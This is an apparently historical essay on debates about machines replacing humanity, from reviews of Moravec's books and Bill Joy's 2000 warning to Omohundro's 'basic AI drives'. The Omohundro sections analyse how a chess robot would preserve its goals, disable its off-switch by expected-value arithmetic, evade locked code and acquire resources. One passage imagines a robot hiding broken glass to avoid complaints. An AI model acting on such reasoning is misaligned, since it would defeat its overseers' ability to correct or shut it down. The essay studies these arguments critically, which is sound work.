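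The button cannot show that you survive the operation, as Moravec wanted it to. If the program copies the neurons accurately, you will report no difference whether or not you are still there, because your report also comes from the signals the program copies. Moravec believed that a person is a pattern of information, so whoever preserves the pattern preserves the person. But his Moon trip raises a difficulty for this view. He wrote that if nobody shuts down the original during the journey, there are two separate versions with different memories. If someone then switched off the one left behind, it would get little comfort from the other's survival. The question never comes up in the operation because the surgeon throws away the original piece by piece.

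Moravec did not expect the person who came through the operation to last long either. People would swap their talents for better ones and merge memories with others, in "a gradual erosion of individuality" that ended in a single community mind. The machines that inherited human culture would change too. Moravec expected decency to survive because a good reputation is useful among immortals, but he also expected natural selection to decide eventually which principles lasted. Selection would keep kindness or music only where it helped its owner compete. Parents can accept being outlived by children who differ from them, but most would want some assurance that the children will keep what their parents cared about, and Moravec could only guess that the machines would.

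Moravec's warning about asteroids and viruses is a good argument for building capable machines, but not for letting them replace people, because people could own the machines and use them for protection.

### What readers made of it

Before Harvard University Press accepted *Mind Children*, it asked McCarthy for an opinion. His letter survives in a computer file, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (December 1986). He told the press to publish, mainly because so many of the ideas would interest readers, and listed nine things to fix. He found the history of computers dull, and called the forecasts of computer power dull "though not inaccurate". He corrected the spelling of von Neumann and an error about the difficulty of multiplying matrices. He also wrote that many of Moravec's ideas for extremely small computers involved wishful thinking that the book did not sufficiently acknowledge. In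 his notes, he asked more generally for the book to be "more frank about its wishful thinking".

As a referee, McCarthy did not object to the prediction that machines would replace humanity. That is only weak evidence that he agreed, and he did say that readers would find only some of the ideas convincing. But he was one of the most senior people in AI, and he treated the end of human dominance as a suitable subject for a serious press.

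Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, was much more hostile in The New York Review of Books in February 1990. He complained that Moravec did not separate established fact from wild speculation, or tell readers that his main assumption was disputed. Penrose called this assumption, that thinking and consciousness are nothing more than computation, strong AI. He described two alternatives. The philosopher John Searle held that a computer might imitate everything a brain does without being conscious. Penrose himself thought that the brain does something no computer can imitate, so computers would never have genuine understanding and would always need people to guide them.

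He also criticized the operation, arguing that as the surgeon removed more of the brain, less of the person would remain to notice what was missing, so awareness might fade without any protest. But he conceded that if strong AI was right, people would eventually have to face something like Moravec's future, even if it took more than forty years.

If Searle is right, machines could still displace people, since a machine can outcompete people without being conscious. But humanity would then leave the universe to heirs that feel nothing, which undermines Moravec's consolation. Only Penrose's position would keep people in charge, and the evidence since then has gone against it. In 1996, as Moravec noted, the program EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that had defeated mathematicians for sixty years, and AI systems have since settled far more famous problems. Someone can still deny that these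 systems genuinely understand mathematics, but they have not remained subservient to human insight in it.

Newspapers and magazines were friendlier to Moravec's book than Penrose was. Perrin (1988) guessed in a *Washington Post* review, *Anything We Can Do They Can Do Better*, that it was "the most lurid book ever published by Harvard University Press", but warned readers that scepticism would be harder after computers had improved another millionfold. Leithauser (1989) found it thought-provoking on every page in a *New Yorker* review, *No Loyalty to DNA*. He regretted that Moravec said so little about the moral and psychological harms, and suggested that a species might make itself extinct by making itself immortal. Kirkus Reviews (1988) told its readers that the robots "won't take over", although Moravec expected that they would.

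*Robot* drew at least eighteen reviews, including one in *Nature*, according to Moravec's list, *Book Reviews of ROBOT*. Writing for mathematicians in *Progress in Robotics*, Case (2000) doubted that robots would compose great sonatas but agreed that most human workers could become unemployable at any wage within forty years. Holt wondered who would pay for a machine that could do everything a human can, since people already produce humans cheaply and without special skills. In the *New York Times*, the philosopher Colin McGinn relied on Searle's thought experiment in which a person follows written rules to hold a conversation in Chinese without understanding a word. In *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, Moravec (1999) replied that the person would need perhaps 50,000 years for each second of conversation. That slowness may explain why the example misleads intuition,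 but it doesn't show that the system would understand Chinese.

This argument was mostly about whether machines could think. The reviewers paid much less attention to whether people could keep control of machines that did. That question became the main subject in 2000, when Moravec took part in public debates at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

### The forecasts in 2026

Moravec's 1998 hardware forecast has held up well. He predicted that within a decade the best supercomputers would be more than powerful enough to match the brain, and in 2008 the fastest one passed a quadrillion calculations per second, ten times his figure for the brain. He expected home computers to match the brain before 2030. In 2025 Nvidia began selling a $1,999 graphics card, the GeForce RTX 5090, that can do about 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second, roughly his figure. This comparison slightly overstates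 his accuracy, because his MIPS measured general-purpose processors, and a graphics card reaches its top speed only on work that it can divide into many similar pieces, though modern AI consists largely of such work. Dan Clemmensen, one of the 1998 commentators, had suggested that specialized chips might match the brain first. Moravec mentioned graphics hardware in his reply, but thought its advantage might not last.

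Moravec was wrong to doubt that anyone would use the biggest computers to develop AI. In a 1998 paper, he asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to develop "one ersatz-human" when real humans were so cheap. Companies now spend billions of dollars on computers for AI because they can train a system once and then run as many copies as their hardware allows. Moravec made the same point about robots in that paper, where he expected factories to train a program once on a large computer and copy it into every robot.

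Robots have developed more slowly than Moravec predicted. He forecast small home vacuum cleaners by 2005, and the Roomba went on sale in 2002, although the early models did not map the house as he had imagined. He expected robots as big as people that could do almost any simple chore by 2010. Companies began taking orders for household robots of that kind only in the mid-2020s, by which time he had expected a third generation with the mind of a monkey.

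In 1998 Moravec compared computer progress to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic was in the lowlands and already under water, chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the highest peaks. He was right that the flood would reach theorem proving well before hand-eye coordination. But he had expected machines to gain common sense by first learning to see and move, as animals did. Developers instead got much of it by training programs on enormous amounts of text, and those programs could hold a conversation long before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen. He predicted a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities for 2040, and as of 2026 machines' movement lags behind their intellectual abilities.

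## How did computer scientists argue in 2000 over robots replacing humanity?

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, took Moravec's forecast harder than any of Moravec's reviewers did. In April 2000, *Wired*, a magazine that usually celebrated new technology, published Joy's long warning about what Moravec had predicted. Computer scientists argued over the warning at Stanford that month and at Carnegie Mellon in October, and they kept arguing in print for years.

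### Joy's warning

Joy was a leading computer scientist who had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system as a graduate student, and later helped design Sun's processors and the Java programming language. But he was not an AI researcher, and he wrote in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. He began to worry in the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which predicted that people would become nearly immortal by merging with robots.

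The passage that troubled Joy most in Kurzweil's book was a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, though Joy didn't know this until he turned the page. Kaczynski argued that people could lose control to machines even if the machines never tried to seize it. As society grows more complicated, people let machines make more decisions because the machines make better ones. Eventually nobody understands the decisions well enough to take them back, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. If people do keep control, it belongs to a tiny elite that no longer needs anyone else's work. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and badly injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the argument. Good had made a similar one in 1970, when he imagined a machine that gained power because people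 kept taking its advice.

Joy borrowed a comparison with South America from Moravec's *Robot*. When the isthmus of Panama rose, mammals from the north crossed it and wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, robot companies would likewise bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Joy also quoted Moravec's caveat that taxes on the robots might support people for a long while, but understood him to believe that humans clearly face extinction.

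Joy had expected chips to stop improving in about 2010, until a physicist told him that circuits built from single molecules had become practical. He now thought progress could continue for another 30 years and make computers about a million times as powerful, which corresponds to 20 doublings, one every 18 months. He therefore estimated that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030, and from there he thought it "only a small step" to a robot species that could copy itself.

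Bill Joy was most frightened by self-replication. He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the construction of machines from individual molecules, because all three might produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, these could multiply out of control. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large facilities, whereas Joy expected that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies, so one disturbed person could do harm that had once required a state.

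This argument is strong for germs, which already copy themselves, but much weaker for robots. A robot that built another robot from scratch would need mines, chip factories and power stations, and Joy did not explain how anyone would get from one intelligent robot to all that in a small step. Software is far easier to copy, but he dismissed runaway copying on computer networks as a nuisance that at worst takes down a network. Yet a program that could do a person's work could spread through computers that people had already built. Solomonoff had recognized this in 1985, when he imagined ten thousand duplicates of the first human-level machine.

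### What relinquishment would have required

Eric Drexler, who had popularized nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system of tiny machines to protect living things from dangerous replicators. Joy thought these machines might attack living things too, and that shields against robots or engineered germs would be just as risky. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for the knowledge behind them.

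Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. An international convention followed in 1972. For the new technologies, he wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, both online and in laboratories. He expected people to resist the loss of privacy, and thought companies would need new protection for their trade secrets before they would let inspectors in. He also wanted scientists to follow a code like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even if they suffered greatly for it.

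The biological weapons convention is a worse precedent than Joy suggested. It has no inspectors, and talks on adding some collapsed in 2001. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Joy acknowledged that verification is hardest when forbidden work looks like permitted work, and that businesses had strong reasons to pursue all three technologies. He never specified which AI research should stop. He designed computer chips, and by his own account faster chips were the main thing bringing intelligent robots nearer. He wrote that he would be obliged to give up his work on software if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous, and that he could imagine such a day.

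Enthusiasts for new technology had little patience with these worries. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published on Extropy.org that May, accused Joy of ignorance of earlier thinking and called his ideas about relinquishment unrealistic. Joy had already met people who told him that his worries were not new. He replied that knowing about a danger does not excuse failing to act on it.

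### The Stanford symposium

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organized a public symposium at Stanford on 1 April 2000 titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?". The announcement, which Engelbart (2000) passed on in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, described the recent books by Kurzweil and Moravec as "not the works of crackpots". Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and John Holland gave talks. Holland had invented genetic algorithms, which breed solutions to a problem by variation and selection. The panelists were the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly, the radio astronomer Frank Drake and John Koza, who had developed a way to breed whole computer programs. An attendee's report, the Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), put the crowd at 700 to 800.

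Hofstadter admitted that he had stacked the panel by inviting nobody who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain, so no one spoke for the views of Searle or Penrose. The panel could therefore skip the argument that had filled the reviews of Moravec's books and discuss how soon intelligent machines would come and whether to stop them.

Moravec answered Joy directly, comparing the new technologies to dynamite in the transcript on organism.earth. Knowledge of how to make dynamite spreads from person to person, and occasionally someone like Kaczynski misuses explosives, but society develops ways to cope, much as animals evolved immune systems once germs began to eat them. If somebody released an engineered disease, he said, there might be considerable damage, but a thousand times as many people would work on defeating it as had created it. He put the chance of stopping the technologies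 at "essentially zero", because any company that made a process slightly better would grow at its rivals' expense. In the 1980s, when their slogan was "automate, emigrate, or evaporate", American manufacturers had learned this from Japanese competition.

An immune response works only if enough of the body survives the first attack. Dynamite has never threatened to kill everyone at once, so its history is no evidence that society would recover from something that did. Moravec's arithmetic also holds only if the defenders are at least as clever as whatever they are fighting, which is a reasonable assumption for a terrorist's germ but not for a robot that has surpassed them. One way he suggested to escape engineered disease was to "become non-biological". That was unlikely to reassure Joy, who thought people who turned themselves into robots would probably lose their humanity.

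Merkle had a more practical answer to the fear of runaway replicators, a design he called the broadcast architecture. Tiny machines would not carry complete instructions and would wait for orders sent from outside. If the transmissions stopped, the machines would stop copying themselves. The design would prevent the kind of accident Joy described, but not misuse by someone who took over the transmitter. Merkle also argued for developing nanotechnology before people with a different view of the world did. When Joy asked him whether the technology was mainly offensive or defensive, Merkle avoided a clear answer, according to the Ceptual Institute.

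Holland and Koza doubted the timetable. Holland thought that people understood intelligence too poorly to build it soon, and compared AI to fusion power, which had taken billions of dollars over five decades without succeeding because the theory was not good enough. One audience member recalled Koza saying that breeding a program to match about one second of brain activity took 10¹⁵ operations, or months on an ordinary computer. Kurzweil replied, much as Moravec had argued about robots in 1998, that a program needs to learn something only once because people can copy it. Holland's comparison has held up poorly, because developers have since built very capable systems without much theory of intelligence. Despite his doubts about the timetable, Koza supported Joy's call for restraint.

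In *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, on his blog The Technium, Kelly denied that replacement was likely. He argued that a new species usually finds a new niche and seldom takes over an occupied one, and that most extinctions have other causes, such as changes in climate. A calculator is better than any person at arithmetic, yet nobody feels threatened by it. Moravec's marsupials are a counterexample, though only one. The calculator comparison is also weak, because a calculator fills a tiny niche, while the machines that worried Joy would do every kind of work.

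Joy put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50%. Late in the afternoon, Kurzweil read out a mock press release announcing that Joy was giving up all work on hardware and software because it might do harm, and the audience laughed. Within half an hour, Kurzweil conceded that it was probably naive to allow completely unrestrained research on everything.

### The Carnegie Mellon conference

On 19 October, Carnegie Mellon marked the opening of a new computer centre with a conference on whether computers would help or hinder efforts to build a good world by 2050. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000) reported that nearly all the speakers expected machines to match or surpass human reasoning within 50 years. They argued mainly about whether such machines would obey people or destroy them.

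Joy took part through a recorded interview and repeated his call for limits. Moravec admitted that one robot of the 1990s could get lost after getting caught under a potted plant's leaf. Gelernter, the victim of Kaczynski's bomb, defended technology as being as natural to people as flying is to birds. He also believed no computer would think until somebody worked out how to make it hallucinate.

Raj Reddy, who had founded the university's Robotics Institute, said that none of the predictions by Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would materialize, because society would not invest billions of dollars in robots that exceeded human abilities. His forecast about investment was wrong about AI in general. He assumed that society would have to decide to pay for superhuman machines, but companies paid for each improvement because the previous one had been useful.

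Herbert Simon, who had won the Nobel prize in economics and helped to found AI, said that the villain is more often a human being than a misbehaving computer, and that people should make the future instead of predicting it. He had reason to be wary of prediction, because in 1965 he had forecast that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985. He expected robots to beat people at football one day and did not mind, since people had gone on playing chess after a computer beat Garry Kasparov. His remark about villains was a fair summary of history up to 2000, but no computer before then had been capable enough to do much harm without a human villain, so that history could not show what more capable machines would do.

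### Would society adapt in time?

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and his colleague Paul Duguid thought Joy had left people out of his account. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) recalled the 1950s forecasts of a nuclear power plant in every home. Protesters, regulators, treaties and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had since almost stopped the growth of nuclear power. Their longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), added that experts in 1974 had predicted 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, when there were about 100. Genetically modified crops had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, until consumers and campaigners turned against them. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the maize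 turned up where it should not have been.

Brown and Duguid compared Joy's fear of replicators to the warning by the economist Thomas Malthus that population would outrun food. A population that doubles every 25 years grows 256-fold in two centuries, while a food supply that rises by its original amount every 25 years grows only ninefold. Population actually grew about sixfold and food kept pace, because farming improved and families in towns had fewer children. They argued that replicators, like people, depend on their surroundings. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently can no longer spread, and people can change the conditions it needs, for example by washing their hands.

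These examples weaken Moravec's argument as much as Joy's. If protest and regulation can greatly slow nuclear power, the chance of slowing a technology is not essentially zero, even when companies want to sell it. Much of the social adaptation that Brown and Duguid described was a milder form of what Joy asked for. They nearly said so when they observed that Malthus had helped prevent the future he predicted, and when they thanked Joy for sounding the alarm.

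But Chernobyl slowed nuclear power because people survived to be frightened by it. Societies generally learn to control a technology from accidents they survive. Joy warned of accidents that would leave nobody to learn from them, and no number of recoverable accidents can rule those out.

Brown and Duguid based their argument about robots partly on the machines' limitations. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was nearly as far as ever from matching the language and common sense of a five-year-old. They also reported that experts at a robotics conference in 2000 had rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings, and had settled on zero on a scale of zero to five. Machines have since learned to hold long conversations and write programs, so this part of their argument no longer holds. Their observation that a society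 of robots would need to pass laws and work through committees holds up better, although a machine would not need its own institutions if it could use human ones.

Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, objected that nobody can foresee what a technology will do. In his reply, excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he pointed out that people still cannot agree whether cars have been good or bad on balance, whereas Joy wanted them to make such judgements in advance. Dertouzos proposed waiting to see whether the fears had any support beyond imagination.

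Whether a technology could kill everyone is a narrower question, and perhaps an easier one, than whether cars have been good on balance, which requires weighing deaths and pollution against a century of convenience. People could also stop using cars at any time. Waiting for evidence is sensible if it arrives while people can still act on it, but Wiener had doubted in 1960 that it would with machines that act faster than their operators can follow.

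### Would software keep up with hardware?

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought Joy was afraid of machines nobody knew how to build. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism", including that people are just patterns of information and that computers will soon take charge of the physical world. He accepted that hardware was improving exponentially, but saw no such progress in software.

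Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. In about 1990, it took an hour. By 2000 he had a much faster laptop with many more files, and the job took all night. This was partly because a program's work often grows faster than its data. If a program compares every file with every other, its work rises with the square of the number of files. On a computer 1,000 times as fast, with 1,000 times as many files, it has a million times as much to do and takes 1,000 times as long. Lanier added that software is brittle, because it "breaks before it bends", and joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity from the superintelligent robots. He also said that each new layer of software has to work with all the old ones.

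Joy had also spent his career struggling with unreliable software, but he took it as a sign that a future full of powerful machines would turn out worse than its enthusiasts imagined, whereas Lanier thought people would never get such machines. The systems of 2026 fit Joy's view better, since they are very capable but still make mistakes that their developers can't predict or fully explain.

Rodney Brooks, who in 2014 would describe AI as a tool and not a threat, called Lanier "a closet Searlean" in September 2000. He meant that Lanier had assumed from the start that a computer could not have a mind. The criticism was fair to some of Lanier's manifesto but did not apply to its complaint about software, which would hold even if a computer could be conscious.

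Kurzweil responded to that complaint the following summer in *One Half of an Argument* (2001). He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar would buy doubled every year. He cited speech recognition as evidence of progress. In 1985, a $5,000 program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and required a pause between words. By 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and could recognize continuous speech.

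The number of words per dollar rose 10,000-fold in 16 years, doubling about every 14 months. This is close to Kurzweil's rate for hardware and far above his rate for programmers, which suggests that most of the improvement came from faster computers and a bigger market. His figures therefore support some of what Lanier wrote. Over 30 years, doubling every six years gives a 32-fold gain, while doubling every year gives a gain of about a billion-fold.

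Kurzweil expected scientists to close that gap by copying the brain's methods rather than by programming intelligence line by line. He cited Lloyd Watts, a researcher who had already modelled more than a dozen of the brain regions involved in hearing. He also argued that the initial design could be fairly simple. He estimated that the human genome contains only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, so most of the brain's complexity must arise as it grows and learns. Programs that adjust themselves to data, such as neural networks, could become complex in the same way without becoming brittle. He predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a brain by 2020, that the software would follow in about 2030, and that machine intelligence would dominate by 2040 or 2050.

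Lanier was unconvinced by such dates. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), which followed his manifesto, he wrote that he suspected Kurzweil of choosing milestones that fitted his curves. Kurzweil replied that the curves became clearer as he added more points.

On software, Kurzweil was right about the outcome and half right about the method. Neural networks that learn from data produced most of modern AI, while scanning the brain contributed little. Lanier described colleagues who hoped that a neural network would grow huge and fast enough to achieve "a moment of insight", and answered that anything in nature or computing that changes quickly cannot change very much. He gave the example of germs, which soon adapt to a new drug but take a very long time to evolve into owls. Neural networks turned out to be an exception, going from labelling photographs to writing essays and computer programs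 in about a decade, mostly because researchers gave them better designs, more data and much more computing power.

Selmer Bringsjord, an AI researcher and logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, criticized Joy's argument in a 2005 lecture, published in 2008. He called the Kaczynski passage fallacious and objected that Joy and Moravec simply assumed that a person is software that could run in any body. He granted that the future might be dark but held that nobody could know this from Joy's reasoning. He thought people should fear what some people might do with robots, not the robots themselves.

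The assumption about persons matters to Kurzweil's hope of living on as a robot, but not to whether machines could displace people. Bringsjord was right that Joy had proved nothing, but Joy had asked for caution because extinction was a likely, or even possible, outcome, and that claim is harder to refute than a claim of proof. Bringsjord also offered a new argument, though he said his case against Joy did not depend on it. If thinking is computation, the world's best researchers should manage to build a thinking machine within some reasonable time. They had been trying since 1950, and he thought 50 years was long enough, especially as nobody had yet built a machine that could converse like a sharp toddler, though several companies have since done so.

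### Who would give the machines their goals?

The participants disagreed about dates, software and whether to stop, but they spent very little time on how to give a machine the right goals. The subject came up at least three times at Stanford. The Ceptual Institute reports that Joy worried about machines with vast information-processing power and no values to guide them, which would do things their makers had not expected. This is close to Wiener's warning, but Joy wanted to avoid building such machines, so he did not need to work out what values to give them.

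Kelly regarded robots as children, as Moravec did, and thought people should train them to be good citizens by "instilling in them values" before letting them go. He did not explain how to do this, and people can't count on a robot starting out with human feelings, as parents can with a child.

Moravec came closest to proposing a method for making robots behave as people wanted. In the talk on organism.earth, while explaining what his household robots could do, he mentioned in passing that owners should be able to supply some of the signals from which the robots would learn, by telling them "just don't do that". Later models would keep track of people's feelings to avoid upsetting them, and would even know that their owner liked to watch *The X-Files*. Training by human approval has since become a standard way to shape the behaviour of AI systems. But a robot that learns to avoid complaints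 might hide broken glass instead of cleaning it up, and Moravec did not discuss what would happen when robots were clever enough to hide things well.

Joy's choice of dangers may partly explain why the debate neglected how to make intelligent machines obey. A plague or a cloud of replicating nanomachines has no goals worth discussing, so the obvious responses are to forbid it or to prepare a defence. Joy treated robots as one more replicator, which encouraged his critics to answer in the same terms. Speakers at Carnegie Mellon did argue over whether intelligent machines would obey, but in Scientific American's report nobody suggests how to make sure that they would. Kurzweil even saw it as an advantage of self-organizing programs that they often behave in subtle ways their designers cannot predict.

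Bringsjord took up the question some years later. He and his colleagues worked on expressing ethical codes in formal logic, so that people could check in advance that a robot's behaviour would stay within the rules its human overseers had approved. He presented this work as an answer to pessimists, and named Joy as one of them.

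## Why did Steve Omohundro think harmless goals could produce dangerous machines?

Moravec expected robots to develop purposes of their own but never explained how. Steve Omohundro argued that a machine could become dangerous without developing new purposes. He had been a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois and had founded a research group on vision and learning. As *AI Researchers On AI Risk* notes, he had worked on lip-reading robots, geometric learning algorithms and StarLisp, a programming language for parallel computers. By 2007 he was running Self-Aware Systems, a company trying to build software that could understand and improve itself.

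He set out the argument in two papers, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) and *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. He also presented it in September 2007 at a San Francisco conference of about 1,000 people, in a talk preserved as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), and at Stanford the following month. In the 2008 paper's abstract, he sets out to refute the natural assumption "that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless".

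### From a goal to a utility function

Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal. His definition covered systems built from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. He thought any such system that could change its own software would come to behave like the ideal agent of economics textbooks, which always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

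Economists had usually defended this ideal with axioms: anyone who accepts certain rules of consistent choice must maximize expected utility. But a program that developed in some complicated way may not obey such axioms, so Omohundro argued from the losses that inconsistency would cause. Suppose a robot prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. If it will spend a dollar's worth of electricity on each move to a place it prefers, it will drive around the loop and end up where it started, having spent three dollars. Other inconsistencies would lead it to accept a bookmaker's bets that lose money however the roulette wheel spins. Omohundro called these faults "vulnerabilities", and relied on a theorem that an agent with none of them must behave as if it maximized expected utility.

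Animals have plenty of vulnerabilities. When Omohundro was young, a bird attacked its own reflection in the bumper of his family's car every day for a month. Evolution removes such faults only if they occur often enough to matter, and the bird's ancestors had never encountered shiny bumpers. Omohundro argued that a machine that could inspect its own code would look for its faults in advance and remove them.

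### The drives

Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that a system will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. His 2007 paper listed four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. The 2008 paper divided them differently and paid more attention to what a machine would do about its own goals. His usual example was a robot whose utility is the number of chess games it wins.

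The robot's first tendency would be to improve itself. A better way of searching for moves raises its chances in every later game, so finding one may be worth more than any single win. This follows only if the robot can change its own code and has enough games left to make the effort worthwhile. Omohundro thought it hopeless to forbid such changes, because an intelligent machine would try to get around a locked operating system. If its designers somehow made the robot averse to editing itself, it might build a second machine to run the improved program.

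A robot that expects to rewrite itself has a reason to make its goals explicit. Programmers may leave a goal implicit in scattered parts of the code, which works until a later version of the robot changes those parts without recognizing that they mattered. Writing the goal out as a utility function avoids this. It also settles how to trade one aim against another if the robot's owner wants it to play checkers as well. The argument assumes that the robot can foresee the changes its later versions will make.

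The chess robot would then protect that utility function. If someone offered to make it prefer checkers, it would refuse because it would win fewer chess games, even though the altered robot would be satisfied playing checkers. Omohundro found three exceptions. A strange utility function might reward its own deletion, and a very large one might take up storage that the robot needs. In a conflict, an agent might also add a desire for revenge even at a loss to itself, and show this desire to its rivals to deter them. Omohundro credited this last case to Carl Shulman.

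An important premise of Omohundro's argument is that the agent evaluates the future by its current goals. Everitt and colleagues (2016) tested this premise mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, and concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a modification and evaluates them with its current utility function. "Harmless" here means harmless to the agent's original goal, which could itself be terrible. An agent that used its future utility function might switch to an easier goal, and one that failed to anticipate the consequences might change its goals by accident. Goal preservation therefore depends on the agent's design, and engineers could build agents without it.

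Omohundro also expected the robot to avoid counterfeit utility. The robot has to store its count of wins somewhere, perhaps in a memory register. If its designers told it to make the number in the register as large as possible, it could overwrite the number and never play again. If they told it to win actual games, overwriting the number would achieve nothing, and the robot would guard the register because a false count would lead to bad decisions. This assumes that designers can define utility in terms of the world and not the robot's record of it, which is hard because the robot knows the world only through its sensors and records. Later theorists studied this problem, now called reward tampering, in detail.

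Simple arithmetic can lead the robot to protect itself. Suppose it will play ten games a day for 100 days and win 90% of them, for a total of 900 wins, but its owner has a one in five chance of switching it off before the first game. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.8 × 900 = 720 wins. If it spends the first five days disabling the switch and then plays undisturbed, it can expect 95 × 9 = 855. It therefore disables the switch, although nobody programmed it to value its own existence.

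This argument works because the robot's utility counts only the games it wins itself. Suppose its utility also counted wins by any other machine the owner runs, and she planned to replace the robot with a program that never loses. Leaving the switch alone would then give 0.8 × 900 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 920 expected wins, making that the robot's better choice.

Finally, the robot would acquire resources. Omohundro pointed out that everything a machine does takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). With more of these, the robot could run more computers and examine more moves. "You're building a chess machine, and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship," he said in San Francisco. This argument assumes that the utility of extra resources always outweighs the effort of getting them, which is plausible if the robot's goal is to win as many games as possible but false if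 its goal is to win one particular game. Omohundro considered the drive to acquire resources the source of most of the frightening scenarios, because a utility function that counts only chess games gives no weight to the resources' previous owners.

He thought the drives could also have good effects. The search for energy and space could lead machines to build fusion reactors and explore the solar system, and creativity might lead them to make music. He also suggested how a weak machine could live beside a strong one. It could scramble its stored energy with a secret key and destroy the key if attacked, so the stronger machine would gain more by trading with it than by robbing it.

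### Why the programmer's intentions are not enough

Omohundro could have accepted Samuel's claim that a machine has only its programmer's intentions and the "subsidiary intentions" derived from them. The drives Omohundro described are subsidiary intentions. The programmer who asked for chess victories never considered that this goal gives the machine reasons to avoid being unplugged, acquire more electricity and take over other people's computers.

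Omohundro was still answering an old objection in 2014. The press release *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, which Cision distributed for his publisher, quotes him on roboticists who tell nervous onlookers that "We can always unplug it!" He replied that a chess robot wins no games in a future where someone has unplugged it. That shows why the robot would have a reason to interfere, but not that it would succeed. A chess robot with two arms and no internet connection would probably struggle to stop someone from unplugging it.

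### What he wanted done

Omohundro called for a science of "utility engineering" rather than a halt to research. This science would let people design utility functions with the consequences they desire, and he presented it as the way to reach Yudkowsky's goal of friendly AI, meaning superintelligent AI that is reliably good for people. In 2007 he had complained that most AI research was about how a machine should form beliefs and make decisions once it has a utility function, when the critical issue was which function to choose. He compared his generation to America's Founding Fathers, who first decided what rights they wanted and then needed a constitution to secure them. He wanted people outside technology to help choose the values, and praised Bhutan for measuring its national happiness.

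Omohundro suggested giving machines goals with built-in limits on resources, but thought that even machines with such goals would have an incentive to get round the limits. His later proposal offered engineers more practical guidance. Müller (2014) described it in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, an editorial introducing a journal issue that included Omohundro's latest paper. He reported that Omohundro now wanted formal methods that could prove systems safe, and a "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy". Under this strategy, people would first build restricted systems, prove mathematically that they stay within set limits, and then use them to help design less restricted successors.

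This seems to conflict with his 2008 remark that trying to stop machines from improving themselves was like whacking moles. The two are compatible if people impose the restrictions while the machines are still too weak to get around them. The method also improves on Good's hope of asking the first ultraintelligent machine how to control it, because people can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. But a proof is only as good as its description of the hardware, the software and the meaning of "safe". For example, a flawless proof that a robot will never cross a fence doesn't cover what it might send over the internet.

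### Would a real machine behave like this?

In *AI prediction case study 5*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed the argument as one of several famous predictions about AI. They separated a weak claim, that AI systems of an ordinary design could develop the drives, from a strong claim, that they very likely would. They thought the weak claim was nearly certain. Each step makes the chess machine better at what its programmers asked for, so nothing in its programming rules the steps out.

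Skeptics wanted more evidence for the strong claim that a machine would turn itself into a utility maximizer. A loop in a machine's preferences shows only that someone could exploit it. People have inconsistent preferences and buy overpriced extended warranties, yet few repeatedly lose money to the same trick. A machine that loses a few dollars a year this way has little reason to redesign itself, unless it already treats every small loss as unacceptable. Redesign is also risky. A maximizer sacrifices whatever its utility function leaves out, so a household robot that can't yet put all its aims into numbers might sensibly leave them as they are. No real machine can calculate the expected utility of every action either, as Omohundro acknowledged.

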